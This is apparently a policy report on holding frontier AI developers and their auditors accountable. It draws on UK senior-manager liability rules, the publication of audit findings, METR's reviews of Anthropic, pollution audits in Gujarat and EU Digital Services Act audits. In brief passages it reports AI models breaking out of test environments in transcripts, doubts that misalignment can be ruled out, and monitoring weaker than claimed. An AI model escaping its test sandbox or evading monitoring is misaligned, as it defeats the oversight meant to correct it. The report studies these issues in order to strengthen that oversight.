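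The PRA's action against Iain Hunter, former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the third successful case under the regime's conduct rules, according to JD Supra. Hunter lived outside the UK, so the PRA accepted a voluntary undertaking equivalent to a ban (Linklaters).

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell* (2025) reports that the FCA fined a director £1,049,500 and banned him for giving the regulator false and misleading information. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust Investment Bank, £99,600 in a case about disclosure to regulators. He has taken the decision to a tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.

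The small number of cases could mean that managers behave better, or that regulators find cases hard to prove. Latham & Watkins reports that the regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That is plausible, since a manager with a written list of duties can't easily blame a committee. But Linklaters calculates that the FCA is investigating the holders of only about 0.02% of senior-manager posts at any one time, so the deterrent may weaken.

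The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes letting firms make some senior appointments without prior approval and removing the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the statute. A bill containing these changes entered the House of Lords on 19 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Managers appointed without prior approval would have the same duties as before. An AI law could likewise require developers to name the responsible executives without requiring a regulator to approve each one.

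### The Online Safety Act: answering for access

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager who could ensure compliance. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the demand, giving false information or destroying records, the named manager also commits an offence if they failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Under section 110, managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them, or if they had held the post too briefly to act.

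This approach would suit AI audits well. A developer could name an executive responsible for giving the auditor access, and a prosecutor would not need to prove that any AI model was dangerous.

Personal liability may be difficult to enforce across borders. By late February 2026, Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to US addresses, none of them through the UK-US treaty on legal assistance, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). When a file-sharing service ignored a notice, Ofcom fined the company £20,000 (Kingsley Napley, 2026). The EU would face the same problem with executives in California, whereas a US federal law would not.

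In April 2026 Parliament also made it an offence not to comply with an Ofcom decision on removing intimate images shared without consent. Kingsley Napley expects that executives could go to prison for this, but Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes the offender as the person who receives the decision, which may often be the company. Members of Parliament rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful AI chatbots (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026).

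### Objections to personal liability

A developer might give legal responsibility to a compliance officer who has no power to delay a release. That officer would be blamed for a decision made by someone else, who would keep their bonus. The law should therefore hold liable whoever can approve or stop the release, which will often be the chief executive. An auditor could check emails and meeting records to see who actually decides.

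Companies can also promise to cover an executive's losses, or buy insurance against them. The FCA bans firms from paying a manager's fine or insuring against it, and an AI law could copy that rule. Insurance for legal costs seems reasonable, because innocent executives need a defence too.

The effect on written records worries me less than it would if liability depended only on what managers knew.

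A manager who has to show that they took reasonable steps needs records of those steps. But staff may stop writing down their doubts if they fear that a prosecutor will read them, and auditors depend on such notes. The law could reduce this fear by providing that a written doubt the developer has shown to the auditor is not by itself evidence of a breach.

Personal liability may deter some good candidates from taking the job. Financial firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deters international recruits, particularly Americans. Those firms also wanted lighter rules, and the Treasury's document contains no count of the recruits they lost. But the concern is serious in AI safety, where experienced people are scarce and the most careful candidates may be the most easily deterred. Limiting criminal liability to deliberate acts would reduce the deterrent.

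Intent is hard to prove, as Scrushy's acquittal suggests. AI makes this harder because the model may carry out the harmful act itself, and Tech Policy Press points out that criminal law requires a human with a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have an easier case against an executive who received a written stop order and told staff to ignore it. A duty to take reasonable steps would cover carelessness without requiring proof of intent, and a fine or ban suits carelessness better than prison.

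### What could an AI executive truthfully certify?

No executive could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. Even METR's fairly favourable review of Anthropic did not rule out misalignment. An executive could, however, certify after reasonable inquiry that:

- the developer ran every test its framework promised for this version of the model, except those listed;
- the auditor received all the relevant results the executive knows of, including the bad ones;
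- the developer gave the auditor all the access it requested, except where listed;
- the executive has read the auditor's findings and any written objections from staff, and approved the release for the reasons attached.

The words "after reasonable inquiry" matter because companies make honest mistakes. Anthropic, for example, overlooked a batch of transcripts when it searched for break-ins. An executive who had certified that search as complete would have been wrong but not dishonest, and should have been liable only for failing to make reasonable checks or to correct the statement once staff found the error.

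An executive could also certify an estimate of the remaining risk as an honest opinion. A court could rarely find such an opinion false unless emails showed that the executive privately believed something else. The executive's certificate, like an auditor's, would need renewing after any material change to the model or its safeguards.

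## What does publishing audit findings achieve?

Publishing an audit finding changes a developer's behaviour only if people outside the company understand the finding and act on it. Vendors named in a public audit of facial analysis software cut their errors sharply within months. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but few appear to do so. Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require publication but let the developer first decide what to redact.

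### From a finding to a fix

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's filter misses half of all requests for help with biological weapons. The developer publishes the finding, and customers, investors, insurers, staff or lawmakers read it. Some of them respond, perhaps by cancelling a contract or resigning. The developer then repairs the filter to avoid losing more customers or staff.

If publication, understanding, response and repair each succeeded 70% of the time, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. Having several audiences makes a response more likely, since only one of them has to respond, but none of them can respond to findings the developer has redacted.

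Readers may not understand the published findings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, so most customers will read a summary and trust whoever wrote it. Experts also have trouble because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, because researchers can't build safety standards on judgements they can't check.

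Customers may also understand a finding and do nothing. A law firm that drafts contracts with the model has little to fear from a weak filter against biological misuse, since an attack would mostly harm other people. An insurer has more reason to care because it might have to pay claims, but only up to the policy limit. The developer's own staff may put the most pressure on it, because they understand the findings and would be hard to replace.

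Even a developer under pressure may choose an easy response, such as dropping a promise from its framework or training the model to pass the one test that the auditor described.

### Who decides what the public sees?

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both give the developer 30 days after receiving a report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Their rules otherwise differ, according to the texts from the Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives. The federal bill also treats the yearly compliance audit differently from the IVO's adequacy assessment.

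| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy |
| What officials receive | The redacted report | The redacted report, plus an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary | The full report for the Under Secretary, and for the Attorney General on request |
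| Who reviews a disputed redaction | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though the Under Secretary may write rules on redactions | The Under Secretary, within 30 days |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Unredacted reports and auditors' papers are exempt | No specific exemption | Reports, summaries and supporting materials are exempt |

In Illinois, the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still withhold the passages it redacted from the public version. The Act penalises a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, so an attorney general who suspected excessive redaction could sue and might obtain the full text as evidence, but this would be slow and expensive.

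The federal bill lets officials see more, but its protection for "risk-prevention mechanisms" could allow developers to withhold the most important findings. For example, a finding that a filter misses half of all dangerous requests describes such a mechanism. The developer would have a legitimate reason to hide that finding, because it could encourage attackers, but also an obvious self-interested one.

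The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO's report. Journalists, customers and the IVO could not, although the IVO could refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary rules against the developer. Presumably, a developer that kept the passage redacted would breach its duty to publish.

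The duty to publish covers the IVO's regular reports but not a supplemental report that withdraws an earlier favourable finding. The public could therefore go on reading the favourable report for six months or more after the IVO had withdrawn its finding.

The bill also keeps the developer's response out of public view. The IVO's opinion on whether that response is adequate goes to the Under Secretary and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A customer would learn that the safeguards were weak, but not whether the developer had refused to improve them. Congress could fix both problems by adding the supplemental reports and the IVO's opinions to the list of documents that a developer must publish.

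The developer also writes the summary. If it described a bad report as a good one, Illinois could rely on its ban on misleading statements about compliance with a framework. The federal bill's narrower rules on false statements don't clearly cover these summaries. Readers could check the summary against the report published with it, but only where the developer had left the relevant passage visible. The Massachusetts proposal avoids some of these problems by having the evaluator publish its own results.

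### Facial analysis: naming the vendors

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from an audit of software that classifies faces by gender. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

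Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, six months after the results became public, and reported the outcome in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
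| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and no regulator had fined them. The two companies that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of the three, which suggests that naming mattered. But nobody had measured them in the first round, so they might have been improving too. The named companies may also have already been working on updates, or tuned their products to this set of photographs.

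Conditions were unusually good for publicity. The result was a single number that newspapers could print and buyers could compare across rival products. The researchers could run and repeat the test without confidential access. Frontier audits often end in a judgement based on confidential evidence, and outsiders can't repeat them. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

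### New York City: a law that few employers visibly follow

New York City's Local Law 144 took full effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid employers to use a tool that scores badly, but relies on publicity to discourage them.

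For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the hiring decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer can say that a human recruiter makes the decision and publish nothing.

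Nearly all the audits that were published showed selection ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects each group, so a tool that selects 40% of men and 30% of women has a ratio of 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Readers can't tell which from the published reports, and that is a serious weakness in a law that depends on them.

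The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

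The department had particular trouble catching employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A missing report should be easier to notice in frontier AI. There are only a few large developers, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act direct officials to publish a list of those that have registered, which anyone could compare with the published reports. A developer is more likely to hide bad news by redacting a published report than by not publishing one.

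### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review was public criticism with no legal sanction behind it. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic's risk report could rule out misalignment, but METR had no power to make the company act. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

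The evaluators had read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic withheld more in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The company said it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

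Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act expressly gives auditors the right to say publicly whether the redactions matter, and both let developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors. Legislators should copy METR's terms, which grant that right. A sentence from the auditor about the redactions would reveal no trade secret and would help readers judge how far to trust the public version.

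*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it had not reached a doubling. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic was to a doubling.

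#### Did anything change?

It is hard to trace any change to the October review. Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access, but it announced this five days before the review appeared, after committing to stronger outside assessment in September. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

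The events after the November criticism are more suggestive of an effect. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so METR's criticism may not have been the cause. Investors can also sue over false statements in an S-1, which gives a company a legal reason to be careful.

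Earlier in the year, Anthropic revised its reports while METR was still reviewing them. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a changed version on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update a second report, on automated research, with the changes that METR's revised review had anticipated. Private discussion with an expert reader probably did more to prompt these changes than any reaction from customers or investors, though the prospect of publication may have made Anthropic take the discussion seriously.

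*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That is true of a voluntary arrangement, in which a developer could respond to harsh reviews by ending the evaluator's access. A legal right of access would prevent this, though a developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

### Can publicity replace penalties?

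Publicity has advantages over penalties because it is cheap, works without a trial, and can push companies to fix weaknesses that break no law. The facial analysis vendors improved their products in less time than most regulators would have needed to open a case.

But New York's experience suggests that publication itself needs enforcement, through a penalty for failing to publish and an official who checks.

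Publicity also works least well for the most dangerous findings. An auditor who discovers a reliable way to get biological weapons instructions from a model can't responsibly publish it, and even a vague description might prompt attackers to search for it. The public would therefore see only a redaction. Dealing with such a finding takes a regulator who can read the full report and restrict the model.

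Penalties also give investors more reason to care about published findings. An investor who reads that a developer broke its safety framework will worry more if a large fine or a stop order could follow. Removing the penalties would therefore make publication less effective.

Publication seems best suited to findings that outsiders can compare and that are safe to release, such as how many promised tests each developer skipped or how long each took to fix a known fault. Even then, auditors may soften grades they know the public will read.

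### Does publicity punish candid firms?

A developer that looks hard for problems and reports them gives its critics more to quote than a rival that barely looks. Anthropic's August report gave critics a lot to quote. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has sections on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz also credited the company with making alarming disclosures voluntarily, but other readers may remember only that they were alarming.

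The favourable audits in New York are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. An employer with a poor score could avoid embarrassment by deciding that the law did not cover its tool, but the scores of employers who published nothing are unknown. There is also little sign that Anthropic has lost customers by being candid.

Compulsory publication reduces the problem because companies can't choose to stay silent. It also helps if the same evaluator examines several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so no company faced scrutiny alone.

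A developer that searches harder will still find more. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three break-ins. If a rival checked 500 transcripts and found no break-ins, its report would look better. But if those 500 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, nearly 300 times the rate Anthropic reported. A law could make the comparison fairer by requiring developers and auditors to report how much they searched alongside every published finding, including a finding of no problems.

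## Do auditors soften findings when penalties are severe?

Auditors often soften their findings when the company they audit chooses and pays them, as a randomised trial in India showed. There is much less evidence that severe penalties alone make auditors more lenient, though there are good theoretical reasons to expect it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own assessors, and would rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest.

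An auditor softens a finding by reporting a problem as milder than the evidence shows, or by leaving it out. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about AI evaluations seldom reveals whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". The most direct way to measure softening is to repeat the auditor's work and compare the results.

### Two reasons to soften

An auditor may soften a finding to keep the client. If the developer dislikes the report, it can hire someone else next year, and other developers may hear that this auditor is difficult.

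An auditor may also soften a finding out of reluctance to trigger a severe penalty. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is probably too weak may hesitate to report that if the finding could take a model offline for millions of users. The engineer might hesitate even if the government paid for the audit and the developer had no say in who did it.

These motives need different remedies, and neither remedy addresses both. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer removes the commercial pressure, while letting someone else decide what follows from a finding helps the frightened engineer.

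A severe penalty can strengthen both motives. If a bad finding costs a developer $1 million, changing auditors is hardly worth it, because the new one has to learn the company's systems. If it costs $1 billion, spending $20 million to switch to a more lenient auditor is worthwhile. So if auditors reported fewer problems after lawmakers raised the penalties, either motive could explain the drop.

### How a larger fine can deter less

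Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that when a court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum fine for every offence may therefore encourage crime. Economists had earlier assumed that lawmakers could choose the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it separately, in which case it can make sense to check rarely and impose the maximum fine on everyone caught.

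The same reasoning can apply to an auditor. In a simplified example, an auditor thinks there is a probability q that a developer broke a rule. If the auditor reports an innocent developer, the developer pays a fine, F, and if the auditor doesn't report a guilty one, some harm, H, results. An auditor who gives equal weight to the fine and the harm reports the developer only if q × H > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + H).

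Suppose the evidence against guilty developers varies, so that q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 80%. Suppose also that every developer the auditor reports has to pay.

| Fine | Harm from a missed breach | Certainty the auditor needs | Share of breaches reported | Average fine per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 50% | 75% | $7.5 million |
| $20 million | $10 million | 67% | 33% | $6.7 million |
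| $20 million | $20 million | 50% | 75% | $15 million |

Doubling the fine from $10 million to $20 million reduces the average punishment, because the auditor reports fewer than half as many breaches. In the last row the breach is twice as harmful, so the auditor is as willing to report it as in the first row. This fits Andreoni's conclusion that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence. An auditor would probably be more reluctant to trigger a huge fine for a late document than for a skipped test on biological weapons.

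The result depends on how strong the evidence usually is. If a promised test is missing from the records, the auditor can be almost certain of the violation, and doubling the fine will nearly double the average punishment. Andreoni was also writing about criminal courts, whereas most penalties for developers are civil and need less proof. The model shows that softening could cancel out a larger fine, but we would need data to know whether this happens in practice.

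### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best data come from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme's formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that failed their audits. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

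Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
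- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also rechecked some plants under the usual system. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

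Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme. This makes it unlikely that the scheme had simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants in the new scheme then polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported accurately. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

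The trial tested the effect of who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. It did not test the effect of severity, because both groups of plants faced the same penalties. But it shows that auditors can report much more honestly while severe penalties remain in force. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

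### Garages, restaurants and failing companies

Competition can make inspectors lenient even when the stakes for the customer are small. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. A failed test usually means a repair bill, so the leniency can hardly come from fear of a drastic result and more likely reflects the wish to keep customers.

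Restaurant inspectors work for the government, so they have no customers to keep. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) still found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A for hygiene. In New York City, a restaurant's score was almost useless for predicting its next one. Inspectors may have been reluctant to give poor grades because a poor grade in the window can drive customers away. They may also have wanted to avoid arguments with owners, or most of San Diego's restaurants may have been clean. The study comes closer to testing the effect of severity than the garage study does, but it does not compare mild consequences with harsh ones.

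Financial auditors must add a "going-concern" warning to their report if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year. Lenders may then refuse new loans or call in old ones, so the warning can itself help cause the company to fail. Research on US bankruptcies has repeatedly found that many of the failed companies, often around half, had received no such warning in their last audit report.

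Auditors may have withheld some of those warnings because they feared causing a collapse or wanted to keep a client, and some failures were hard to foresee. They also err in the other direction, since most companies that receive a warning survive the following year.

None of this research varied the penalty while keeping the method of hiring auditors the same. A regulator could test the effect of severity by repeating a sample of audits before and after a change in the maximum fine. If auditors missed more problems after the fine went up, and nothing else had changed, the higher fine would be the likely cause.

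### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The closest digital parallel to a frontier AI audit is the yearly audit of the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). If the auditor's opinion of a platform's compliance is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The platform then reports how it will address them.

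These auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion in the second round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, but anyone can check these counts against the published reports. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* adds that only one service, Stripchat, received a fully positive opinion, and that Temu and XNXX had not published a report.

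Auditors gave negative opinions most often on a fairly concrete duty, which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a complaint of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. In 43% of the reports, the auditor found that the platform had failed to do so.

Auditors were more cautious about the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedures and paperwork. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules about when to do this, but did not judge whether the platform should already have assessed a particular feature. There were no settled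 standards for such judgements, so the auditors were not necessarily softening their findings.

#### Opinions that auditors withheld

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their systemic risk duties, because the European Commission was already investigating them. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to do this in many cases. Its stated reason was that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

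Whatever the reason, the audits were least useful on the duties where an audit mattered most. For example, AliExpress's first auditor gave no opinion on the duties for which the Commission later fined the company.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored the industry group's advice. It gave X negative opinions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the company. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not provide it.

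X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Companies can change auditors for good reasons, and X has not said it wanted a more lenient one. But X was one of only two providers that changed auditors after the first round, and the only one of the 19 with negative opinions on systemic risk.

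A critical auditor does not always lose the client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of all its visitors, but it kept FTI as its auditor.

The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Platforms may have improved, but the percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the share would also fall if auditors withheld opinions that their predecessors would have made negative.

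#### What the Commission did with the audits

The audits do not seem to have driven enforcement. The Commission opened its cases against X, AliExpress, Meta and Temu before the first audit reports came out in late 2024. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and KPMG attributes 15 investigations to the replies. Three of those investigations had ended by then, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. An audit could have prompted some of the later requests, but in fining Temu, the Commission relied on products that a testing organisation had bought for it.

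Albert reports that the Commission had not formally objected to the withheld opinions by December 2025. If the Commission accepts this practice, a platform under investigation can go years without an independent opinion on its most important duties.

The DSA experience is consistent with auditors softening findings to avoid serious consequences, but it does not prove that they do. Comparing opinions on different duties does not show whether severity matters, because the maximum fine is the same for all of these duties. An open investigation makes a penalty more likely, but it also raises the auditor's legal risk and the chance that important evidence is missing, so any effect on the auditor's opinion can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

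Auditors will soon face these choices with an AI developer. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties for very large search engines, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If ChatGPT's timetable resembles that of earlier services, its first audit report should appear in early 2028.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

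If a regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a common fund, the developer can no longer reward leniency. Assigning auditors by yearly lottery would work poorly for frontier AI, because there are few qualified auditors and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning takes a lot of time. For example, a regulator could appoint an auditor for three years and bar the developer from dismissing the auditor without permission.

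If lawmakers want developers to keep choosing their own auditors, they can still make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These measures would not help an auditor whose only reason for softening a finding is fear of taking a model offline.

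Repeat checks discourage softening whatever the motive, because they give the auditor a reason to fear being too lenient. If an auditor softens five findings and a second team independently has a 20% chance of rechecking each one, there is a 67% chance that it rechecks at least one. Rechecking works well for tests that the second team can run again on the same version of the model, but less well for judgements, such as whether managers take safety seriously, because two honest auditors may disagree.

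**Reporting to the regulator.** In Illinois the developer has 30 days to publish the audit report after receiving it, which gives it time to press the auditor for changes. The FRONTIER Act avoids this for IVO assessments, because the Under Secretary of Commerce receives each report when the developer does. But a developer could still press for changes to earlier drafts. It needs some chance to correct factual errors in them, so a sensible rule would be to keep every draft and let the regulator see what changed.

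Direct reporting could make a fearful auditor more cautious, because the finding goes straight to someone who can act on it.

**Separating facts from sanctions.** An auditor may find it easier to write "the filter missed 50 of 100 dangerous requests" than "this model should be withdrawn", and someone else can then decide what to do about the filter. The FRONTIER Act mostly works this way, but an IVO must decide whether a risk is "imminent", which triggers the 72-hour referral for an emergency order. An IVO reluctant to trigger such an order could call the risk serious but not imminent. It would be better to require the IVO to estimate how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, and let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether the risk is imminent.

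The same principle would help when DSA auditors withhold opinions. During an investigation, an auditor could decline to say whether the platform had broken the law but would still have to report the evidence.

### Would the FRONTIER Act keep assessors honest?

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm that wants to become an IVO must send the Under Secretary a plan describing its staff and how it would test safeguards, prescribe and check corrective action, and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

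A very large developer would still choose its own IVO, and nothing in the bill stops it from switching to another. The bill forbids developers from basing a compliance auditor's fee on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to regulations. Those regulations should ban such fees and require a developer that drops its IVO to explain why to the Under Secretary. They should also give the outgoing IVO a chance to reply.

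The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But it doesn't require a minimum share of findings to be rechecked, so a busy or timid official might never use the power. Regular random checks, as in Gujarat, would be a stronger deterrent.

#### Would assessors warn too much?

An IVO would lose its licence if models it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

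An IVO that can lose its licence over a weakness it didn't mention has a reason to warn about every weakness it can think of. Suppose its licence is worth $50 million, and it sees a 2% chance that a doubtful safeguard will fail and it will lose the licence as a result. Mentioning the safeguard saves it $1 million on average. If the only downside of a warning is an awkward meeting, the IVO will mention this safeguard and many less doubtful ones.

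But the developer may resent the warning. If mentioning the safeguard makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to drop a $20 million contract, the warning costs the IVO $2 million on average, and the IVO does better by keeping quiet. Over-warning is therefore more likely if the developer cannot easily replace its IVO. That is a reason to plan for over-warning when giving IVOs more independence, but not to withhold that independence, because IVOs that fear being replaced may stay silent about real dangers.

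The bill's wording discourages IVOs from over-warning in vague terms. A general remark that the safeguards might be insufficient would not protect an IVO, because it would not identify the relevant problem or an adequate fix. But an IVO could still list 60 specific weaknesses when only three mattered. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and estimate the probability of each failure. After a few years, officials could compare the estimates with what happened and see which IVOs exaggerated.

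#### Immunity favours reassurance

The immunity rule pushes in the opposite direction. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims generally cannot sue the licensed IVO that assessed it, even if the IVO was careless. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost billions of dollars of property could not sue even if the misconduct was wilful.

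The immunity covers losses connected with a catastrophe that has happened, so it probably would not cover a developer's claim that a mistaken warning had driven away customers. The developer would need some legal ground, such as breach of contract, and the contract might rule out such a claim. But an IVO could face more legal risk for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger.

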